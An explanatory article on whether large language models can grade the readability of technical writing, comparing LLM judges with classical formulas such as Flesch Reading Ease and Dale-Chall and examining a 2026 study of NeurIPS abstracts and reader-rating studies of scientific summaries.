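# Language models as graders of the readability of technical writing

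## Readability, the formulas that estimate it, and language models as judges

Readability is how easily a given reader can read and understand a text. For about a century, teachers, publishers and armed forces have estimated it with classical formulas, which are fixed equations that turn counts of words, syllables, sentences or unfamiliar words into a score. In the past few years, researchers have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the same purpose. They show the model a text and ask for a score or a school grade. A model used this way is usually called an LLM judge.

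Anyone who uses such a score has to decide whether to believe it, whether they are an editor sending an abstract back for rewriting or a researcher arguing that a whole field writes worse than it used to. Checking the score against a readability formula is not enough, because language models and formulas can disagree. For example, they disagree about whether abstracts at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, have become harder to read. A position paper from 2026 attributes this disagreement to the language models, arguing that they give higher scores for surface fluency (grammatical, smooth and conventional wording), whether or not the content is easy to understand.

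Nearly all users of readability tools still use formulas rather than language models. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, searched the Scopus database for peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that applied a readability tool. They found 337 that used formulas and five that prompted a language model. The search covered only titles, keywords and abstracts, so the count is rough, but the difference is very large.

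### Four meanings of one word

Researchers disagree about what a readability score should match to count as correct. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, distinguish three kinds of evidence about readers: comprehension tests, ratings and real-time reading. Many datasets contain none of these, only a difficulty level that the writer or publisher chose.

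A comprehension test measures what readers have understood, using multiple-choice questions or a cloze test, in which the tester deletes words (usually every fifth) and readers fill the gaps. Better results count as a sign of a more readable text. But DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, a survey generally favorable to the formulas, concedes that researchers are not sure what reading tests measure. A good result may reflect prior knowledge, memory or easy questions.

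Reader ratings are simpler to collect. A person scores how easy a text was to read, or picks the easier of two texts. In CLEAR, a widely used corpus of excerpts for school readers, each excerpt has a continuous score that a statistical model estimated from about 111,000 such comparisons by 1,100 people. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) categorized the reasons raters wrote down for sorting 90 short explanations by GPT-4 into elementary, high school and graduate level. The raters cited wording and terminology most often, but those who chose the two higher levels also often cited where the topic falls in the curriculum. A rating can therefore reflect a text's topic as well as how it is written.

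An assigned level involves no reader. In the OneStop corpus, language teachers rewrote "Advanced" newspaper articles into "Elementary" versions, relying on experience rather than fixed rules. Vajjala and Lučić (2019), in *On Understanding the Relation between Expert Annotations of Text Readability*, point out that developers typically train readability models on such texts, which reflect the writer's perspective, and that little experimental work connects experts' levels to what the intended readers understand. Assigned levels are easily confused with readers' judgments. Belem and colleagues compare their metrics with "human judgments" on five datasets, but the labels in two of them are assigned levels. In one, a science writer produced summaries at three levels of complexity, and in the other, school science explanations carry the grade of the curriculum they belong to.

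Reading ease is how smoothly people read a text in real time. An eye tracker records how long the gaze rests on each word, which words it skips and how often it jumps back. Longer rests, fewer skips and more backward jumps indicate that the text is harder to read. Rudolf Flesch introduced the best-known readability formula in *A new readability yardstick* (1948). He thought data on how easily adults read would be a far better criterion than children's test answers, but nobody had such data at the time. Gruteke Klein and colleagues now have eye movements from 638 adults, and both formulas and language-model judges predict them poorly.

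These measures often move together, and on technical writing they can come apart. Take this invented passage:

> We train the head on the soft labels of the old net. The gate then drops each key whose rank falls below the floor. This keeps the cache small and the loss flat.

A machine learning researcher would recognise most of the passage. A head is a part of a neural network, soft labels are another model's probabilities, a key is an entry that the network uses to look up earlier text, and the loss is the error that training reduces. The passage defines none of these terms. A newcomer might well read through it quickly, since almost every word is short and common. If asked to rate it, the newcomer could call it easy because of its wording or hard because of its meaning, depending on how the question was phrased. A publisher might assign it to beginners for its short sentences, or to graduate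 students for its topic. The result of a comprehension test would depend on the questions. Anyone could answer "What does the gate drop?" by copying words from the passage, but a newcomer could not say what a key is.

### What the formulas count

Flesch's Reading Ease formula uses two averages, sentence length in words and word length in syllables:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

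The scale runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means an easier text. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch sets 60 as the minimum for plain English and lists scores for familiar texts: 65 for *Reader's Digest*, 39 for the *New York Times*, 32 for the *Harvard Law Review*, 10 for a standard car insurance policy and minus 6 for the US tax code.

Suppose an abstract averages 22 words per sentence and 1.94 syllables per word. The sentence term is 1.015 × 22 = 22.3 and the word term is 84.6 × 1.94 = 164.1. Subtracting both from 206.835 gives a Flesch Reading Ease score of 20.4, well within the "college graduate" band. Cutting a tenth of a syllable from the average word raises the score by about 8.5 points, about as much as cutting eight words from the average sentence. Papers in a field whose standard vocabulary includes *optimization* and *regularization* will therefore score as hard to read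 almost regardless of their sentence structure.

Flesch derived the coefficients from comprehension data in the McCall-Crabbs *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*, a set of short school passages with questions. McCall and Crabbs had intended the lessons as practice exercises, not as a measure of how hard texts are. According to DuBay, the formula correlates 0.70 with the 1925 edition of the lessons and 0.64 with the 1950 edition.

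Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall used the same lessons for a formula that they also published in 1948, and which they meant as a correction to Flesch's. In place of syllables it counts the words missing from a list of 3,000 easy ones:

Dale-Chall score = 0.1579 × (percentage of words not on the list) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence) + 3.6365

The result is the school grade of a reader who can answer half of the test questions on a passage, and a separate table corrects it at the upper grades. Robert Gunning based his Fog Index, another formula of the period, on a standard of 90 percent correct answers, so it tends to give higher grades. A score of "grade 9" can therefore stand for different degrees of understanding in different formulas.

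The formula that word processors and research papers now often report as a grade came from the US Navy. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 enlisted personnel at four technical schools. Each sat a standard reading test and then cloze tests on nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals, on subjects such as welding, fog and when to salute. The researchers gave each passage the lowest grade at which half of the people reading at that grade filled in at least 35 percent of the gaps. Then they fitted the equation to the 18 results:

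Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

For the abstract above this gives 8.6 + 22.9 − 15.6, or grade 15.9, roughly the last year of college.

The new equation was fitted to only 18 passages, and the fit was loose. Kincaid and colleagues write that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade level, but their own is less accurate than that. In the values they tabulate, it misses the tested grade by about two grades on average and comes within one grade for only five of the 18 passages. It would probably do worse on new passages, since these are the ones used to derive it. Sailors presumably knew more about saluting than about rope, which would explain two of the misses. They coped with the passage on saluting at grade 5.8, where the formula gives 9.3, but needed grade 16.1 for a passage on the construction of fibre rope,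 where it gives 11.8.

None of the three equations contains a term for the reader's knowledge, for definitions or for the order of ideas. The passage about heads and keys has 33 words, 35 syllables and three sentences, which gives a Reading Ease of 106, beyond the easy end of the scale, and a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 1.2. By that measure a seven-year-old could follow it. Dale and Chall's list helps little, since *head*, *key* and *gate* are everyday words used here in a technical sense. Adding a definition for newcomers, "A key is a stored summary of an earlier word that the model can look up," makes the text score as harder, with Reading Ease falling from 106 to 98 and the grade rising from 1.2 to 2.7. Reversing the order of the sentences would change no score.

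Under Flesch's counting rules, each abbreviation, figure or symbol counts as one word of one syllable, which affects technical prose in particular. Spelling out "SGD" as "stochastic gradient descent" replaces one word of one syllable with three words totaling eight syllables, which worsens the score. Software may count abbreviations differently, so two programs can disagree about the same text.

Anderson and Davison (1986) object more generally, in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, that long and rare words go along with difficulty but often don't cause it. For example, *unladylike* and *rustproof* each appeared only twice in a five-million-word corpus of school reading, but most children can work out both words from their parts. Anderson and Davison cite an estimate that well over half of the roughly 240,000 words in printed school English are transparent in this way.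 Some technical words, such as *preprocessing*, are also transparent, while others, such as *eigenvalue*, are not.

Defenders of the formulas never claimed that the features the formulas count cause reading difficulty. DuBay argues that the scores have tracked comprehension tests from the beginning, and that this is enough for a rough guide. His survey also shows that the guide is less useful for readers who already know the subject, who are the audience for much technical writing. In the 1950s George Klare and colleagues gave 989 Air Force trainees the same technical material in versions at about grades 7, 12 and 16, keeping every technical term. Trainees remembered more of the easier versions and read them faster, but men who already knew the subject gained little, if anything, from the easier style.

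### How a language model produces a score

An LLM judge could in principle respond to everything the formulas leave out, because it takes the whole text as input, and a missing definition or a muddled order can change its score. But it has no published equation, and nobody fitted it to the test results of a particular group of readers, so the meaning of its score depends on how someone set it up.

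The model is given a prompt containing the text, an instruction and a scale. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, since overtaken by newer versions. They used one prompt to ask for a school grade from 1 to 12 and another to ask for a score from 1 (easy) to 100 (hard). They also wrote a longer version of each, with instructions to consider sentence structure, discourse structure, vocabulary and clarity. If a scale comes without definitions, the model has to decide for itself what each number means. Grossman and Chen tried to define the scale more precisely. They put the definitions of the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference, a standard scale of language proficiency, into the prompt where human raters had used those levels, and asked for a number from 1 to 6.

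The direction of the scale also needs checking. Flesch's scores rise as texts get easier, while in the 1-to-100 prompt just described, a higher score means a harder text. Belem and colleagues used a 0-to-100 scale, and the signs of their correlations show that higher scores meant easier texts.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule then picks one. If the rule draws at random according to these probabilities, the same text can get a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the rule always takes the most likely token, so in principle the same text gets the same score on every run, though that score may still be wrong. Belem and colleagues ran their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, at temperature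 0.

Taking only the most likely token also throws information away. Suppose that for one text the model gives probability 0.5 to the score 6, 0.4 to 7 and 0.1 to 5. For another text it gives 0.5 to 6, 0.4 to 5 and 0.1 to 7. Both texts get a 6. Yet the model leans upward on one and downward on the other, and an average over the possible scores keeps that difference:

expected score = sum of (probability of each score × the score)

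The two texts now get 6.3 and 5.7. To compute their scores, Grossman and Chen find the position of the score in the output and go through the candidate tokens there from most to least likely, stopping at the first that is not a number. They then multiply each number they reached by its probability and add the products. They don't divide by the total probability of those numbers, so the result is slightly low if some of the probability went to other tokens. The method requires access to the token probabilities, which is one reason to use open models, as they did. With a closed model that returns only text, averaging many random draws approximates the score but costs more.

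The finer score is useful because judges tend to give the same few scores. When Belem and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100 on school science texts, 81 percent of the answers were one of three values.

Grossman and Chen then combine the model's score with a formula's. They ask the model how confident it is in its rating and use the answer to weight its score against the formula's. Before combining the scores, they rescale both by the mean and spread of the dataset, so the combined score shows how readable a text is relative to the others in the dataset but no longer gives its readability level.

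### When two scores agree

Whether that loss matters depends on what a user wants from the score, and the usual agreement statistics do not all measure the same thing.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures how consistently one score rises with the other, whether or not the relation is a straight line. Gruteke Klein and colleagues report Pearson and repeat the analysis with Spearman in case the relation is curved. Kendall's tau is the share of text pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Belem and colleagues use tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties, which are common when a judge gives many texts the same score. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of levels. It penalises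 each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two levels and compares the total with the total expected by chance, so 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Any correlation depends on the texts used to measure it. Anderson and Davison describe a study by John Bormuth in which features of the text accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variation in readers' results, over a very wide range of difficulty. When other researchers repeated it with seventh-grade students and texts suited to them, the figure dropped to between 20 and 40 percent. Abstracts from a single conference probably differ less in difficulty than a primer and a physics textbook do. A high correlation from a mixed corpus is therefore weak evidence that the same tool can detect differences in difficulty between abstracts.

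A high correlation can also hide a large error. DuBay describes a formula that predicts grade 9 for a grade 7 text. If its predictions are two grades too high for every text, its correlation can still be 1. Here are five imaginary texts, each with the grade at which readers pass a comprehension test and the grades two judges gave it.

| Text | Readers' grade | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
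| 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 | 7 |

Judge A puts the texts in the right order, which is perfect rank agreement. Its Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with the readers' grades are all 1, even though every grade it gives is off by three. Judge B swaps two pairs of neighbouring texts, which lowers its Pearson and Spearman correlations to 0.8 and its Kendall correlation to 0.6, but none of its grades is off by more than one. Judge B has better absolute agreement, which is about the levels themselves, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.8 against 0.31 for judge A.

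Judge A is the better tool for finding out which of two drafts is easier to read. But if a journal accepted only texts at grade 8 or below, judge A would reject texts 3, 4 and 5. All five would qualify by the readers' results, and judge B would pass them all. An editor could correct judge A's scores by subtracting three from each, but would need the readers' grades to discover the error, because it doesn't affect the correlation of 1.

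## NeurIPS abstracts since 1987, where formulas and judges disagree

The 2026 position paper mentioned above reports the disagreement between formulas and judges on NeurIPS abstracts. It scored the abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024 with readability formulas and with LLM judges. It also ran formulas on 2.8 million papers from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and on 24.5 million from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

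NeurIPS abstracts have become much harder to read, according to the formulas. Their average Flesch Reading Ease score fell from about 24 in 1987 to 13 in 2024. Among Flesch's own examples, the first score is somewhat below the *Harvard Law Review* and the second is almost as low as a car insurance policy. The language model judges' scores stay roughly flat from 1987 to 2022 and then begin to rise, which would mean that abstracts are getting easier. The authors argue that these scores fail to reflect a real decline in readability, and that NeurIPS should adopt measurable writing standards, including a readability threshold.

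### What the Flesch decline amounts to

A fall of 11 points can come from small changes in wording. If word length had stayed the same, the average sentence would have had to grow by 10.8 words (11 ÷ 1.015), which readers would probably notice, since NeurIPS sentences average about 22 words. If sentence length had stayed the same, the average word would have had to grow by only 0.13 syllables (11 ÷ 84.6), or about one extra syllable in every eight words. An author could add that many to a 150-word abstract, about 20 syllables, by writing "utilize" for "use" ten times.

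Longer words probably explain most of the rise in Flesch-Kincaid grade, at least in recent years. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, compared trends in arXiv abstracts before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In about 403,000 abstracts on artificial intelligence, the yearly change in grade was 0.54 grades higher after that date. Syllables per word account for 81.7 percent of that difference, or less than 0.04 extra syllables per word each year, while sentence length contributes little.

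The decline began before ChatGPT and extends beyond NeurIPS. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, found a steady fall in readability across 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015, which they link to a growing use of general scientific jargon. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, and found that words were getting longer before any author could have used a language model. But in some fields readability rose for years. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* reports that Flesch scores rose slowly from 2000 until October 2023 and then fell by about 0.2 points a month.

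The position paper's authors stress that every measure they tried points the same way. They list 15, but two of these are simply words per sentence and syllables per word, and the 13 formulas share most of their ingredients. Flesch Reading Ease and the Flesch-Kincaid grade use exactly the same two averages. The Automated Readability Index, as *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) gives it, replaces syllables with characters:

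Automated Readability Index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

Like Flesch's score, the Coleman-Liau Index combines word length and sentence length, but with different weights. Longer words worsen the scores from nearly all the formulas, so their agreement adds little to what Flesch's score already shows. The formulas can also disagree. Flesch Reading Ease rates the paper's own abstract as easier than 93 percent of NeurIPS abstracts, while the Dale-Chall formula rates it as harder than 69 percent. Its words are short, but many are evidently missing from Dale-Chall's list of easy words.

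Flaws in the early data are unlikely to explain the fall. NeurIPS published fewer than 100 papers in 1987, and Flesch scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points across papers, so the 1987 average is uncertain by roughly 2.5 points either way, much less than the 11-point fall. Text extraction is a more serious worry, because the early conference data runs each paper's full text together in one field, and abstracts from before 2008 had to be collected separately. Kosch and colleagues, for example, found a trend in repeated phrases in their CHI files that vanished once they removed a publisher's copyright notice, which was more common in some years than in others. But the NeurIPS decline speeds up after 2015, when extraction should no longer have been a problem.

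It is less clear why the formula scores fell. The paper rejects the field's growth as an explanation, on the grounds that other arXiv subjects grew at comparable rates without scoring as badly, but elsewhere it describes those subjects' growth as slower.

### What the authors asked the judges

The study used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen2.5 32B. Each model scored each abstract three times under each of three prompts, at temperature 0.7, and the study kept the median of the three scores.

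The prompts come from *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025), a study of how to measure the readability of scientific summaries for the public. In all three, the model rates a text's "reading ease" for an adult reader on a scale from 1 (requires expert background knowledge) to 5 (readable by the general population). The simple prompt contains only this instruction. The "own reasoning" prompt adds an instruction to use the model's own judgment and not to apply Flesch-Kincaid or any other formula. The third prompt also bans formulas, and it includes advice on communicating science drawn from the American Society for Cell Biology. According to this advice, a highly readable text focuses on the big picture, avoids or explains jargon, uses analogies and stresses the importance of public support for exploratory research.

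The authors then standardized the scores. For each model they took the mean and standard deviation of its scores from 1987 to 2022 and computed:

standardized score = (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Expressing scores in standard deviations makes harsh and lenient judges comparable, but it hides how large a change is on the original scale. The paper's confidence intervals imply that one standard deviation is between about a quarter of a point and a full point, depending on the model and prompt. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations could therefore be 0.05 points out of 5 for one judge and 0.2 for another. Both are too small to be much use to an editor assessing a single abstract.

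The paper does give unstandardized averages for two groups of papers, the most cited tenth and the least cited tenth of each year.

| Judge | Simple prompt, most / least cited | Cell biology advice, most / least cited | Own reasoning, most / least cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.24 / 2.08 | 2.15 / 2.04 | 2.30 / 2.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.80 / 1.47 | 1.57 / 1.29 | 1.76 / 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 / 1.99 | 1.73 / 1.48 | 2.38 / 2.13 |
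| Mistral 7B | 3.11 / 2.72 | 3.85 / 3.37 | 3.54 / 3.17 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.35 / 2.91 | 3.66 / 3.32 | 3.47 / 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.19 / 1.96 | 1.89 / 1.67 | 2.33 / 2.06 |

Scores vary far more from judge to judge than between the two groups. The cell biology advice makes four judges stricter and the other two more lenient. Mistral's score of 3.85 is hard to take literally, since it places NeurIPS abstracts closer to the general population than to experts.

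### The surface fluency explanation

According to the paper, the judges give too little weight to difficult words and sentence structure and reward surface fluency instead. Text written with AI help is very fluent, so the judges rate recent abstracts as easier while the formulas rate them as harder.

There is good evidence that AI-assisted text tends to do badly on the formulas. In *Not too long do read* (2025), language models' summaries of papers score as harder to read than researchers' summaries on all seven formulas tested, and also harder than the original abstracts. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower Flesch scores for US grant abstracts that show more signs of AI involvement. Some NeurIPS abstracts from 2023 and 2024 probably had AI help that lowered their formula scores.

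The evidence for the rest is thin. Nobody read the abstracts for the study, so it cannot show whether the judges or the formulas were closer to readers' experience. It also cannot show that fluency affects the scores, because it did not vary the fluency of any abstract while keeping the content and vocabulary the same. To save computation, the study removed a line in the prompts that asked the model for its reasons. Those reasons would have been weak evidence, since the model would have written them after giving its score, but they might have suggested what to test.

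The timing is also hard to explain by surface fluency. AI assistance can explain the rise in judged readability after 2022, which is based on only two conferences, but not the flat scores of the previous 35 years, when people wrote abstracts without chatbots. For surface fluency to explain those flat scores, human authors would have had to become more fluent at about the rate needed to offset their longer words. That is possible, since authors may have edited more carefully once competition for places grew, but the paper includes no measurement of it.

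They do cite Cachola and colleagues to support the claims that AI writing assistants optimize for surface fluency and that judges miss the decline. But the cited study did not examine writing assistants or test the effect of fluency, so it supports neither claim. Its main finding is that language models match readers' ratings of scientific summaries better than formulas do. Cachola and colleagues also interpret the difference in nearly the opposite way. In their view, the formulas depend on surface features, while the models take account of deeper ones, such as how much background a text requires and whether it explains its terms.

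Even the direction of the disagreement differs from that in Cachola and colleagues' comparison of ten collections of scientific summaries and abstracts. Their best judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave arXiv abstracts an average of 1.31 out of 5, the lowest of the ten, while the Flesch-Kincaid formula ranked them second easiest, behind only a set of summaries written for children. The judge's score reflected the difficulty of the abstracts, and the formula's did not. The NeurIPS study mainly shares with this work its prompts and the general observation that judges and formulas often disagree.

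### Other explanations for the gap

The simplest alternative is that the formulas and the judges measure different things, and both are right. The judges are instructed to assess how much background knowledge a reader needs. An abstract on training neural networks required expert knowledge in 1987 and still does, however many syllables its words have. If authors replaced short technical words with longer ones, the Flesch score would fall, but a judge following its instructions should give the same score.

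The scale may also leave no room for a decline. Cachola and colleagues report a median of 1 for arXiv abstracts, so at least half of them already had the lowest possible score. In the NeurIPS study, this could well apply to Gemma 4, whose averages lie between 1.29 and 1.80. Taking the median of three runs makes the problem worse, because it mostly hides small movements near the bottom. If a judge gives an abstract a 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise a 2, the median will be 2 only about 3 percent of the time. But Mistral's and Mixtral's averages were between 2.72 and 3.85, so their scores had plenty of room to fall. The lack of room therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless those two judges behaved differently from the average trend.

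Under every prompt, all six judges rate the abstracts of the most cited NeurIPS papers as easier than those of the least cited, by between 0.11 and 0.48 points. Flesch Reading Ease also rates the most cited as easier, at 20.8 against 18.7, but Dale-Chall, Coleman-Liau and one other formula rate them as slightly harder. The judges evidently respond to something that varies from paper to paper but did not change much on average between 1987 and 2022. It could be the topic, for example, if the judges find theoretical papers harder and those papers also get fewer citations.

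The rise after 2022 may partly reflect a real improvement that most formulas cannot detect. Hubarava and Ineichen used a parser, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The longest chain of links shows roughly how deeply the sentence's phrases are nested. This depth had been steady or increasing, but it began to fall after 2022. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 21.36 million abstracts from all fields and found the same combination of harder vocabulary and simpler syntax in 2024. When they had ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts that researchers in China had written in 2020, the words became longer and the sentence structure became simpler. Other models and prompts gave the same result. A judge that responds to sentence structure could reasonably score such abstracts as easier to read.

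Readers might not agree, because text with simpler syntax can be harder to understand in other ways. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) found that arXiv abstracts from after ChatGPT's release had fewer basic connectives and fewer words shared between sentences, which suggests weaker links between ideas. Hubarava and Ineichen found relatively more modifiers before nouns and fewer prepositional phrases. "Sparse attention cache compression" has a shallower structure than "compression of the cache for sparse attention", but a newcomer has to work out how its four words fit together. Hubarava and Ineichen say it would take studies with readers to find out whether these changes affect reading time or comprehension.

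The wording of the prompts has little effect on the trend. Two of them forbid the use of formulas, which could push the models to disagree with Flesch. The simple prompt has no such ban, and Cachola and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes tried to calculate a Flesch-Kincaid grade when given it. Yet it produces the same trend in the NeurIPS study, which also limited each answer to 32 tokens and so left little room for calculations. The cell biology advice could also have favored recent abstracts, since it rewards big-picture framing. NeurIPS abstracts use about 50 percent more sensational language than in 2015, with especially sharp increases in words that stress novelty and scale. But the two prompts without this advice produce the same trend, so the advice cannot be the main cause, though the models may favor such framing without being told to.

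Another possibility is that the formulas are wrong about NeurIPS abstracts. Both Cachola and colleagues and Belem and colleagues found that scores from language models follow human judgments more closely than the formulas do. This evidence only partly applies to NeurIPS abstracts, because the ratings Cachola and colleagues used came from online workers reading summaries of popular science papers, not from researchers reading abstracts in their own field. For those researchers, a word like *regularization* has five more syllables than *noise* but may take no more effort to read.

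The formulas can also understate difficulty. Cachola and colleagues point out that Flesch-Kincaid scores acronyms as easy to read because they are short. In NeurIPS titles, acronyms rose from 0.33 per 100 words in 1987 to 3.21 in 2024. If their use grew similarly in abstracts, the formulas may have understated how much harder the abstracts became for outsiders.

The six judges are small models, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters active at a time, and the authors acknowledge that larger closed models "may recover more of the classical readability signal". This would be easy to check, and much stronger models are now available. But the caveat assumes the formulas are correct. If a larger model's scores also showed, as Flesch scores do, that abstracts have become harder, the model might have detected a difficulty that the smaller ones missed, or it might just penalize long words more. The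 study has no reader ratings to distinguish these explanations.

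## How well judges match human assessments of scientific summaries

Cachola and colleagues compared scores from five language models and eight formulas with the average ratings that members of the public gave to 60 summaries of ten papers. This is a much smaller set of texts than the NeurIPS abstracts, and each summary had about 20 ratings. All five models matched the readers' ratings better than any formula did, but the size of their advantage is uncertain because there were so few summaries.

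### The summaries and their readers

The ratings come from *Know Your Audience*, a study by August, Lo and colleagues (2024) of which readers benefit from simpler summaries. They sampled ten papers that had been popular on Reddit's science forum in 2019, on topics from public policy to nanotechnology. For each paper, a science writer wrote a Low summary for high school students and a Medium summary for college-educated adults. The High summary was made up of lightly edited sentences from the paper. In two further experiments, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote the Low and Medium summaries.

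The readers were 593 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read three summaries, one per level, and after each one answered "How easy was it for you to read the article?" on a scale from 1 to 5 (easiest). In the data that Cachola and colleagues used, 66 percent of the ratings were 4 or 5, and 17 percent were 1 or 2.

Cachola and colleagues count six summaries per paper, two by the science writer and four by language models. This count excludes the High version, so they apparently tested no text taken directly from a paper.

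Few of the readers knew the topics. In 806 of the 1,779 ratings that August and colleagues collected, the reader had never heard of the topic, and in 59 the reader claimed to have written research papers on it. Some of these 59 claims are probably false, because all but five came from the second experiment, which was the only one open to workers without Mechanical Turk's "master" status and the one from which the researchers removed the most people for cheating or technical trouble.

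A summary's average rating depends partly on how well its readers already know the topic. Readers who had never heard of a topic rated the science writer's Low version 1.49 points easier than the High version. Among the readers who knew the topic best, the difference was not statistically significant.

### Correlations on 60 summaries

The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with readers' average ratings. The signs are set so that a positive correlation always means agreement with readers. The 95 percent intervals, which the paper does not report, were calculated from its correlations and the number of summaries.

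| Measure | Pearson correlation | 95% interval | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.54 | 0.33 to 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.33 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.31 to 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.51 | 0.15 |
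| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 | −0.10 to 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.35 | 0.02 |

The remaining three formulas, Gunning's Fog Index, Spache and Linsear Write, have Pearson correlations between −0.06 and 0.21.

The intervals use a standard method, the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly the same size everywhere:

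z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

For the best model, r = 0.56 gives z = 0.63. With n = 60 the margin is 0.26, so z lies between 0.37 and 0.89, which converts back to a correlation between 0.36 and 0.71.

The best model's interval overlaps heavily with Dale-Chall's, but the difference could still be significant. Both measures scored the same summaries against the same ratings, and a test that accounts for this can detect smaller differences. Cachola and colleagues used one, the Williams test. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best model, the p-value is 0.02 against Flesch-Kincaid, 0.14 against Dale-Chall and 0.13 against Coleman-Liau. At the usual threshold of 0.05, its lead over Flesch-Kincaid is significant, but its lead over Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, the two best formulas, could be chance. No other model has a significant lead over those two either. All five models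 came out ahead, but this is only mildly reassuring, since they scored the same 60 summaries and probably make similar mistakes.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The calculation treats the summaries as independent, but there are six for each paper, and all six summaries of a paper on nanotechnology may be hard to read. If the ratings depended entirely on the topic, the sample would effectively be ten papers, and the interval for the best model would run from −0.11 to 0.88. The correct width is presumably between that and the calculated one.

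Which model is best also depends on the statistic. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest Pearson correlation but one of the lowest Kendall's tau values among the models. Mistral 7B, a tenth of its size, has the highest tau. The table gives results for the "own reasoning" prompt. With the cell biology advice in the prompt, Gemma's Pearson correlation falls to 0.33, below the correlations for Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau.

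The two formulas that respond least to sentence length, Coleman-Liau and Dale-Chall, agree best with readers. If the average sentence grows from 20 to 25 words and nothing else changes, each rises by only about 0.3 grades, compared with about 2 for Flesch-Kincaid and 2.5 for the Automated Readability Index. Similarly, Flesch Reading Ease, which gives sentence length less weight relative to word length than Flesch-Kincaid does, agrees better with readers. These differences in agreement are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that long sentences did not bother these readers much.

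Flesch-Kincaid was the most common readability measure in the 18 papers on plain-language summaries that Cachola and colleagues surveyed, and only four of the papers used a language model. They recommend dropping Flesch-Kincaid for judging these summaries and using Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau together with a language model. Their significance tests support this recommendation more clearly than they would support replacing formulas altogether.

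### How noisy ratings limit a correlation

A correlation of 0.56 sounds modest, but even a perfect judge would not reach 1, because the ratings contain noise. One reader is tired, another happens to know about nanotechnology, and a third is generous with fives. Averaging over readers removes much of this noise but not all of it. The share of the variation in the averages that reflects real differences between texts is called their reliability. It depends on the number of readers per text, k, and on the correlation between two single readers' ratings, r:

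reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The highest correlation to expect from a judge that knows each text's true average is the square root of the reliability.

Each summary had about 20 readers. If two readers' ratings correlated at only 0.1, meaning that nine tenths of the variation came from the reader or from chance, the reliability of the average rating would be 20 × 0.1 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 0.69, and the ceiling on a judge's correlation with that average would be 0.83. At 0.3, the ceiling would be 0.95. Cachola and colleagues report a kappa of 0.6 between readers after reducing the ratings to "high" (3 or more) and "low". If readers agreed that well on the full scale, the ceiling would be 0.98, which seems optimistic because their ratings depended so much on familiarity.

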